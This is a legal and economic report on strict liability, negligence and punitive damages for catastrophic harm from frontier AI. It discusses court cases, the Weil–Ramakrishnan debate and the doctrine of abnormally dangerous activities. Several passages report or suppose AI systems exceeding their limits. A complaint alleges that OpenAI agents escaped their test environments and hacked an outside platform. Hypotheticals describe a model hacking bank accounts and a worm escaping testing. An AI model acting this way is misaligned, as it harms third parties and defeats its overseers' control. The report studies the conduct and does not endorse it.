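# Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic AI harms

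## How accident law applies to AI developers today

Some legal scholars, campaign groups and legislators in the United States want frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were careless. In the best-known version of the proposal, courts would also add punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been disasters, because nobody could collect the full sum from the company responsible after a real disaster. Both ideas start from tort law, the law under which people sue over accidents. American judges have made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version.

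### Torts and damages

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. If badly stacked firewood rolls downhill through a neighbour's fence, the neighbour has a tort claim even without a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses how broadly tort law therefore applies. Everyone, including a company that trains AI models, owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property they foreseeably put at risk.

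Most accident claims are for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove four things. Suppose a driver reads a text message at the wheel and hits a cyclist:

- *Duty*: the driver owed care to other people on the road.
- *Breach*: reading the message fell short of that care.
- *Causation*: the cyclist would have ridden on unhurt if the driver had been watching.
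- *Damage*: the cyclist has a broken leg. Had the car stopped an inch short, the driver would have been just as careless, but the cyclist would ordinarily have no claim.

What counts as reasonable care depends on precedent, expert opinion and industry custom. A defendant who broke a safety statute, or ignored practices that competitors follow, will usually struggle to defend itself in court. Following regulations helps, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance as necessary, not sufficient, to show reasonable care.

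Strict liability does not require a breach of duty, so people must pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The keeper of a lion that escapes from a sound, properly locked cage must still pay the person it bites. Courts apply strict liability to only a few activities, chiefly keeping wild animals and "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Courts weigh six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and they are slow to add new activities to the category.

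Products liability is a special set of rules for harm from defective products that someone sells or commercially distributes. For example, a buyer who is scalded when the handle of her new kettle comes off can sue the manufacturer. Van der Merwe and colleagues call products liability a mixture of strict rules and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state, though lawyers often describe it as strict.

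A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as the cyclist's hospital bill and missed wages. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter, as they might if the driver had been drunk and racing.

### Why it matters who pays

Economists care about these rules because they can correct negative externalities, which are costs that an activity puts on people who have no part in it. For example, a dye works might pollute a river and destroy the catch of fishermen downstream. If the owner never pays for the lost fish, the dye is too cheap, the works makes too much of it, and a filter looks like a waste of money. Making the owner pay corrects all three problems, and no official has to decide how good the filter should be.

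Suppose a company's activity has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of harm to strangers, and a $1 million precaution would remove that chance. The expected harm is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so the precaution is well worth buying. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes would therefore buy it, but a company that will never have to pay saves $1 million by skipping it.

Suppose the company is worth only $50 million. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected bill is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, and skipping the precaution is again cheaper. Van der Merwe and colleagues give this ceiling as one reason tort law works poorly for catastrophes. They add that judges sometimes find ways to limit "enormous" liability even when the defendant could pay.

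### Where AI developers stand

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence covers a good deal, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. In one, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a developer releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built otherwise.

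The first of these no longer looks far-fetched. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped their protected environments and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI found out days later.

How a court would apply negligence to such an event is much less clear. There is little case law on what reasonable care means for a company training a general-purpose model, and precedent builds up slowly because most tort claims settle. Misuse by third parties is particularly difficult. Courts now tend to excuse a developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned about many kinds of misuse. But courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states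 to differ over AI in the same way. A California statute prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Negligence law also has gaps unrelated to catastrophe. The duty of care protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and only narrowly against financial loss or distress. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's carelessness causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fix this by widening the duty.

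### Is a chatbot a product?

Plaintiffs would often be better off under products liability, where they may not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the doctrine developed around physical goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in California it covers tangible products, not services. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that most courts that had considered the question had declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one.

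The first important ruling on a chatbot came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to invented personalities. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and killed himself. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported her central holding that the app can be a product for the purposes of a products liability claim, but only so far as the claim concerns defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

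Conway also held that the defendants owed a duty of care sufficient for a negligence claim, and that Google could be liable as a component maker. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought the ruling on component makers had implications for any company that supplies a language model for someone else's app. That would matter to frontier developers, since much of their business is supplying models to other firms.

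*Garcia* is a weak precedent. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, warns against reading the decision as a finding of fact. In July 2025 Conway refused the defendants permission for an early appeal, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. No jury heard the evidence, no higher court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are not bound to follow it. Ramakrishnan, writing after the settlement, still considers it an open question whether software is a product or a service, because no state court has clearly decided it.

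### The suits against OpenAI

A California court may be the next to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, so the case could succeed even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI's answer mainly disputed causation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had pointed Raine towards help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

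Other families later sued, and on 3 February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* order brought suits from several counties together before one court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* connects them to a single OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The order settles only where and how the cases will proceed, as does an April 2026 ruling in a federal case over a murder and suicide. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to put that case on hold while a similar one went through the state courts, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

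Some of the newer suits involve violence against strangers, which is closer to the harms that concern the proposal's supporters. Seven suits concern the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities, and that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not challenge her. In a Florida case over a 2025 campus shooting, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A decision on that motion would bear on misuse in general, not only on cases involving chatbots and troubled users.

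Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the July hacking incident, and Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

None of these suits appears to have produced a verdict yet. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) describes families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. In the closest case to reach a verdict, which concerned social media, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing features that harmed young users. That verdict suggests that plaintiffs can win a case about software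 design on ordinary negligence, whatever courts decide about product liability.

All of this litigation concerns harm to individuals, or at most to the victims of one gunman. No court appears to have judged a claim for mass harm against an AI developer. The closest case is a complaint that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and seek an order, not damages, so even a victory would not settle what a developer owes after a catastrophe. The complaint also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that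 the combined insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The proposal and its authors

The proposal would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable when those models cause the kinds of harm that make them abnormally dangerous. Courts would also award punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that are small enough to compensate but show that a much larger one could have happened. These punitive damages address what the law professor Gabriel Weil calls uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so large that nobody could collect damages for it. Since the developer would never pay for such a catastrophe, Weil would charge it for the risk earlier, while the company is still solvent and the courts still function.

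Weil proposed strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic AI harms in a 2024 paper, since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. The economist Robin Hanson had published a forerunner in 2023 under the name "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it, and Hanson suggested extra damages that would grow with the number of warning signs of foom in a given accident. In a 2024 article in the *Temple Law Review*, Renee Henson argued for strict liability on the ground that AI qualifies as an abnormally dangerous activity. Matthew Scherer had already proposed strict liability in 2016 for AI systems that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe, but most of the early writing dealt with narrower machines such as driverless cars. Legislators have since drafted bills that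 take up parts of the idea.

Ramakrishnan's article is the fullest case against strict liability. He defends negligence as the better foundation because it is general enough to reach harms that specialised rules may miss, such as those from a stolen model or one that the company uses only internally. He also thinks stricter rules could lead developers to hold back models that largely benefit people who never pay for them. But he wants courts to extend negligence in several ways, and he thinks government regulation is urgently needed in any case. He largely sets aside what is fair between the two parties to a lawsuit, arguing that preventing a biological catastrophe plausibly matters more. Weil takes much the same approach, so the two disagree mainly about how developers would behave under each rule.

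## What strict liability would change compared with negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan use a distinction that the economist Steven Shavell drew for accidents in general in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Care level is how carefully people do something, and activity level is how much of it they do, if any. A driver who watches the road is taking care, while one who stays home on a foggy night is reducing activity. Both choices protect pedestrians, but Shavell argued that negligence law controls only care.

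### Care and activity

Even a careful driver will sometimes hit people. Under negligence he owes nothing for those accidents, so he has no financial reason to consider pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. Strict liability makes him pay for everyone he hits, so he will go only if the trip is worth more to him than the effort of driving carefully plus the harm he can expect to do. Likewise, taxi firms that never pay for unavoidable accidents can leave that cost out of their fares, so passengers take too many rides.

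Courts could in principle solve this by treating too much driving as negligent. Shavell thought they rarely try because they lack the information to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would earn it $30 million. Taking all the care a court would demand costs $5 million. Even with that care, the model has a 1% chance of doing $4 billion of harm to strangers, which leaves $40 million of expected harm. The developer has enough money to pay for any harm the model does.

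- *Negligence*: the careful developer owes nothing for the remaining harm. It expects to make $30 million minus $5 million, or $25 million, and it releases the model.
- *Strict liability*: the developer must also count the $40 million. It expects to lose $15 million, and it holds the model back.

If the release is worth only $30 million in total, strict liability gives the better result, because the release would do more harm than good. Ramakrishnan objects that the model may also help people who never pay for it, which could change that conclusion.

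*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) later described a second advantage of strict liability, which is that it encourages precautions that courts cannot assess. Suppose a construction firm has an old crane and could buy a safer one. The firm may know that no victim could prove it should have replaced the crane, so under negligence it can keep the old one. Under strict liability it pays for any crane accident, so it will buy the new crane if that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. The court needs to determine only whether the firm caused the harm and how large the harm was.

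AI developers make many choices like this, such as how long to keep testing a model after the first tests find no problems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for strict liability, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies keep their design, training and safety decisions private.

Shavell acknowledges that strict liability can add very little if ordinary care removes nearly all the risk. The case for applying it to AI depends on a good deal of risk remaining even when developers are careful. The Future of Life Institute asserts that such risk remains, comparing frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives.

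The other limit is that strict liability gives victims less reason to take small precautions, such as wearing reflective clothing on a dark road, because they can expect compensation unless they were obviously careless. Under negligence, they bear the cost of unavoidable accidents themselves. Shavell thinks the effect on victims usually matters less than controlling the people who create the risk, since people want to avoid being run over even if the driver will pay. He is less confident where only property is at stake. That distinction applies fairly well to AI, because people can do little to protect themselves from an engineered virus, but a company can install security updates and keep copies of its data. It might do less of both if a developer would pay for any cyberattack.

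### Failures that no known precaution would prevent

Weil's case for strict liability applies this reasoning to a technology that its makers do not fully understand. It has four steps:

1. No known precaution would prevent some of the ways in which AI systems fail.
2. In a negligence case, courts ask only whether the defendant took reasonable precautions.
3. A developer that takes the known precautions will therefore not pay for those failures, and the people they injure will bear the cost.
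4. Since the developer will not pay, it has no financial reason to invent a precaution that would work.

The first step is the least controversial. Weil wrote in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody knows how to build AI systems that stay reliably safe however capable they become. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil refers to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan does not dispute that such behaviour exists, and he writes that researchers do not yet understand some of the most severe risks well.

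In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts in a negligence case to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. Weil compares this to a case where an SUV hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have managed with a lighter car.

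Weil may slightly understate the reach of negligence law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, points out that American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not only what is common. A court could therefore find a developer negligent for omitting a precaution that none of its competitors used either. But someone would still have to identify the precaution, and Weil is concerned with cases where no such precaution exists.

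Older work in economics supports the fourth step. Shavell noted in 1980, crediting the judge and scholar Richard Posner, that firms will do too little safety research under negligence if courts do not count research as part of reasonable care. Weil adds that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung accepted in 2024 that only strict liability would reward developers for going beyond established practice. More recently, the law professor Kyle Logue has argued in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that making businesses pay for the harm their AI does can encourage safety innovation better than negligence, but only under certain conditions. Logue reaches a different conclusion about AI that gives financial or legal advice.

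### Whether a release can itself be negligent

Ramakrishnan's main reply is that Weil gets the law wrong in his second step. He first questions the distinction between care and activity. Releasing a dangerous model could count as doing too much of one activity (releasing models) or as doing a broader activity (developing and releasing models) carelessly. He finds the second description more natural, but he does not think the label matters much, because courts can hold that a defendant should not have gone ahead at all.

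He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a ball while standing outside a cricket ground. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

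These cases show that a decision to go ahead can be negligent, but they do not show that courts would often reach that conclusion about AI. *Lance* requires a product to be too harmful for anyone to use, and a general-purpose model that helps millions of people with their work is hard to describe that way. Lord Reid's remark did not decide the cricket case, since the club won.

Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury consider whether a whole activity was negligent. He expects them to treat AI differently from driving, because people generally accept that a motorist may take the scenic route but do not accept unpredictable behaviour as a company's excuse for releasing a dangerous system. Jurors would probably not distinguish between care levels and activity levels as economists do anyway, since California's standard instructions mention neither and tell them to decide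 how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a model without being able to control the danger.

He also looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, for example, describes thorough testing before and after each release. This evidence is weaker than it might seem. Weil predicts that courts will consider only precautions, and a developer who agreed with him would choose the same defence, so it would take verdicts to show which of the two views is right.

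If Ramakrishnan is right, a court in the earlier example could compare the developer's $25 million gain with the $40 million of expected harm and find the release negligent. The developer would then hold the model back, just as it would under strict liability.

The two rules still give a developer different incentives when a release is worth the risk. If the expected harm falls to $20 million, the release does $5 million more good than harm, so a court should not call it negligent. Suppose that $8 million of research would produce a new safeguard and cut the expected harm to $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would spend the $8 million to save $15 million in expected damages. Under negligence, it would not be liable for the harm in either case, so the research would save it nothing unless a court were willing to hold that it should have done research whose results nobody yet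 knew. Weil's point about inventing new precautions therefore holds even if courts are as bold as Ramakrishnan expects.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan agrees that proving negligence can be too hard for victims, and he would change negligence law to make it easier. Under his malfunction rule, a plaintiff could get to a jury by showing only that the model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way. One of his examples is a chatbot that agrees with a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. The jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer had been careless.

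Courts already allow this kind of inference in other accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, or "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows otherwise. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could decide what counts as a malfunction by asking whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. He also describes a stronger version of the rule, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

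The reasoning is that a gross malfunction usually means the developer either skipped a check that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks most victims in such cases could eventually find other evidence, but the search costs money and lowers the settlement they can expect. They may also struggle to find an expert witness. Many people who understand these systems used to work for the frontier companies and may still own shares in them, and others rely on the companies for access to their models.

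When plaintiffs have to prove carelessness, their lawyers dig up facts about the company that the public and regulators can use. The complaint in the Raine case, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Easier proof gives plaintiffs less reason to look for such evidence, and strict liability gives them even less. Ramakrishnan thinks they would still look, because signs of serious wrongdoing lead to larger awards. He also objects to burdening injured people who have good claims in order to inform the public.

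The malfunction rule only partly answers Weil. It would help a victim who suspects an ordinary lapse but cannot prove it. But the inference of negligence makes sense only if gross malfunctions usually come from carelessness, and Weil's argument concerns the ones that do not. A developer that had taken every known precaution could use its records to rebut the inference. The victim would then have to argue that the release itself was unreasonable. If juries ignored the records and found for the victim, the rule would in effect be strict liability.

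In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), the torts scholar Mark Geistfeld gives a reason to define malfunctions narrowly. Developers give AI safety measures goals such as "do not crash", so any crash counts as a failure to do what the developer intended, however good the design. Geistfeld argues that a malfunction test in products liability would therefore make developers pay whenever a safety measure was less than perfect, which he calls a "perfection tax". The objection applies less to Ramakrishnan's rule, which covers only egregious behaviour and lets the developer defend itself.

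### When the developer cannot pay

Everything so far assumes that the developer can pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan argues that if it cannot, negligence gives it a better reason to be careful than strict liability does. Economists, including Shavell, have made the general point since the 1980s.

Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it might as well take the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had acted reasonably, in which case it would survive. Ramakrishnan adds that this would give a company's lawyers more influence, because they could tell its leaders that good safety practice might save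 the business.

Ramakrishnan gives a more detailed example in a footnote. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can buy a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime, each of which reduces the chance further. The cost and risk figures below are his, but the last two columns are this report's own calculations. Expected cost is the price of the regime plus the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the resulting loss, which is $5 billion for the developer and $200 billion for society.

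| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime because that gives it the lowest expected cost, $60 million. Society would do far better with the comprehensive regime.

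Under negligence, the result depends on what the court considers reasonable care. If the advanced regime meets that standard, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after a catastrophe. The basic regime would cost $60 million, so the developer buys the advanced one and halves the risk. Ramakrishnan's argument holds in this case.

The argument fails if the court demands the comprehensive regime, because obeying costs $200 million, while ignoring the standard and buying the basic regime costs only $60 million. The developer therefore ignores the standard and behaves as it would under strict liability. Shavell noted in 1980 that if the standard is so high that people prefer to break it, they are in effect strictly liable. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, but on his own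 figures the incentive is never large enough to make it adopt the comprehensive one.

The advantage of negligence is more fragile in practice because real developers would not know the standard in advance. Suppose a jury would certainly find the basic regime careless. The advanced regime is then cheaper for the developer only if the chance of losing in court under it is below 40%. Ramakrishnan says that the malfunction rule would leave the developer only a small chance of escaping liability. In this example that would not be enough, and the developer would go back to the basic regime. Making negligence easier to prove therefore reduces how much it helps with insolvency.

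The result can also reverse for a richer company. If the developer had $40 billion in assets, its expected costs under strict liability would be $410 million with the basic regime, $250 million with the advanced and $240 million with the comprehensive. It would choose the comprehensive regime, even though it could pay for only a fifth of the damage. Under negligence, with the advanced regime as the standard, it would adopt only the advanced one. Ramakrishnan reports that the leading AI companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so $5 billion in assets is probably too low for most of them. However, thorough safety measures might also cost them more than $200 million.

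The threat of insolvency can also lead a developer to take bigger risks after a catastrophe. While it waits for a trial that might ruin it, it has little left to lose and may gamble in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence might reduce this temptation, because the company would have some chance of winning and would not want the jury to hear that it had since become reckless. But he expects the problem to arise under any form of liability.

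Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address insolvency. In an economic model by Chen and Hua, however, no liability rule leads to fully efficient research into reducing AI's extreme risks, and regulation that limits those risks can work better than relying on liability alone.

### The argument from fairness

People may also favour strict liability because they think it is fair, even if it would not make anyone more careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil appeals to this intuition with the example of a person hit by rubble from nearby blasting. The victim would expect the people doing the blasting to pay, however careful they had been, because they chose to create the danger and stood to gain from it, while the victim did neither.

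The idea is old. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine on an English road set fire to a haystack. The judge said that the owner ought to pay for the damage if the machine was profitable, and that if the profits could not cover the damage, the machine was a public nuisance and should be stopped. Keating, writing in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes a similar idea in justice-based theories of tort law, which hold that having injured someone is itself a reason to take responsibility for the injury, though other reasons may outweigh it.

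Fairness matters most when a release is reasonable and still hurts people. In the version of the example with $20 million of expected harm, the developer should release the model under either rule. Under negligence, it expects to make $25 million while strangers bear the harm. If only the total across everyone matters, the only objection to this is the lost incentive to do research. Someone who cares about fairness will also ask why strangers should be left with the losses from a release that profits the developer.

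Many people have the opposite intuition, that it is unfair to make someone pay who did nothing wrong, and most accident law follows that view. Ramakrishnan thinks ideas about justice between the two parties are central to tort law, but that both the law and ordinary morality are divided over when those ideas call for strict liability. He also wants to consider people outside the lawsuit, who would have a complaint too if strict liability led developers to withhold a tool that protects the public.

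Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many of them already have insurance that would cover an injury, and making the developer cover the same injury raises the total cost of insurance. They would lose overall unless the gain in safety was worth more than the extra cost. This objection seems strongest when the people at risk are also the developer's customers, who would pay for its liability through higher prices. It is weaker for people who buy nothing from the company.

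Strict liability would also provide little of the compensation that fairness seems to require after the largest catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute says that catastrophic harm should not go without a remedy, but in Ramakrishnan's example, the victims of the $200 billion catastrophe could recover at most $5 billion from the developer, or 2.5 cents for every dollar they lost.

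## Whether developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

A court could impose strict liability on AI developers without a new statute by holding that developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. To do so, it would have to extend a doctrine that began with a case about a flooded coal mine. No plaintiff appears to have argued for this in court yet, but Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, expects that one eventually will.

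### From a flooded mine to the restatements

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had contractors build him a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule from the case, people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes keep it there at their own risk, provided that their use of the land is "non-natural". The judges had reason to worry about reservoirs, since H2O's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, part of an open casebook, mentions at least two major dam failures in the years before the decision.

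The meaning of "non-natural" has never been settled. It could describe any use that changes the land from its wild state, an unusual use, or a use that does not suit the surroundings. American lawyers inherited this uncertainty with the rule, and much of the later argument has been about how unusual an activity must be for strict liability to apply.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, tried to settle the matter in its "restatements", which set out judge-made law as numbered rules. A restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. The first one, in 1938, applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities and required that they be uncommon. Shavell concludes that the drafters apparently invented this requirement, and he found no other country that uses it to limit strict liability.

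Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) gives courts six factors to weigh:

1. how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is;
2. how serious the harm is likely to be;
3. whether some of the risk remains even with reasonable care;
4. how uncommon the activity is;
5. how unsuitable the place is;
6. how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) says that an activity does not need to meet all six factors and that most courts still use this version of the test. Maine's highest court adopted it only in 2009, in a suit by homeowners who blamed nearby blasting for damage to their property.

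The Third Restatement (2010) replaced the six factors with two requirements in section 20, which is reproduced in course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The drafters deliberately left out the activity's value to the community.

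Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable for injuries from flying rock, but not for injuries to a pedestrian who trips over one of its cables. If a court held that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because a model might help someone design a virus, the developer would not be strictly liable for a chatbot's bad tax advice.

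### The leaking tank car

ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990) summarises the best-known case in which a court refused to label an activity abnormally dangerous. American Cyanamid was shipping acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, in a railway tank car that sprang a leak in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. Judge Moran, who heard the case first, wrote that 2,000 to 4,000 gallons spilled and about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. State officials ordered the railroad that ran the yard to decontaminate it, and the railroad sued American Cyanamid. Moran held American Cyanamid strictly liable, but a federal appeals court reversed.

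Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, treated negligence as the normal rule and saw no reason to abandon it where people can avoid a hazard by being careful. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a sound tank, so the leak probably meant that somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car. The railroad could sue for negligence over that failure. Henson also quotes Posner as writing that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities".

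A plaintiff suing an AI developer would therefore have to show that a highly significant risk remains even when developers are careful, not just that the model was dangerous. The incidents so far do not clearly show this. Porcaro calls OpenAI's July 2026 hacking incident, which involved at least four breaches, a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, but he writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the breaches, the incident resembles the leaking tank car, and negligence law can deal with it.

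Porcaro's more general argument is better. He expects every safeguard to be imperfect because the models accept any text as input and do not always respond in the same way, and because the field is changing fast. This suggests that some risk will remain, but it does not show how much.

### Henson's and Weil's arguments

Henson applied the six factors to an AI system in use, although it was not a frontier model. American hospitals use the software to decide which patients should get extra nursing and appointments. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the software passed over some who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Henson finds that three of the six factors favour strict liability, because the risk is high, reasonable care cannot eliminate it, and the harm is serious. The other three are harder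 to meet, because such software is common, suited to hospitals, and valuable when it works.

The example is least convincing as evidence that care cannot control the hazard. After reporting the problem, researchers worked with the manufacturer to test a version that predicted patients' health as well as their costs, which reduced the bias by 84%. Such a large reduction from one design change suggests that careful developers can control this kind of bias. Henson considers the remaining 16% unavoidable and estimates that it might harm almost four million Black patients, but she reaches that figure by treating 16% of the original bias as 16% of the patients.

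Henson would also change the test for AI. She would drop common usage and suitability of place, and add a factor for harms that developers could not have foreseen even with reasonable care. If a court found that factor present, it could apply strict liability without considering the others. She cites research in which AI systems that read medical scans could identify patients' race, although nobody had trained them to, and the researchers could not work out how.

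This change would conflict with the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. However, a developer can foresee a kind of harm without knowing how it will happen. Ramakrishnan notes that leading developers have publicly promised to guard against severe misuse, and their 2023 commitments to the White House mention weapons development. Such a company would have difficulty claiming that it had never considered biological weapons. The unpredictable failures that concern Weil are also foreseeable in this sense, since researchers expect such failures in general but cannot identify specific ones in advance.

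Weil relies on the existing test more than Henson does, but he does not claim that it clearly covers AI. When a critic on an online forum wrote that even Weil thought advanced AI was very unlikely to meet the legal definition, Weil replied by quoting his paper. In it, he wrote that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, "at least with current technology", because they require so much computing power. The remaining question would be whether a highly significant risk persists despite reasonable care. Weil thinks it does, but he acknowledges that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and that courts applying the doctrine mechanically would probably not do it. He argues that they should do so anyway if persuaded that advanced AI carries a significant risk of human extinction.

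The same critic's stronger objection is that courts have usually applied the label to dangers that people had already seen and agreed about. The judges in *Rylands* knew about burst dams, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Atomic energy is a partial counterexample, because the Second Restatement's commentary treats it as unavoidably dangerous even though Henson reports that no American nuclear accident has exhausted even the operators' first layer of insurance. It is only partial because people already knew by 1977 what a nuclear explosion could do.

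### Training, internal use, access and weights

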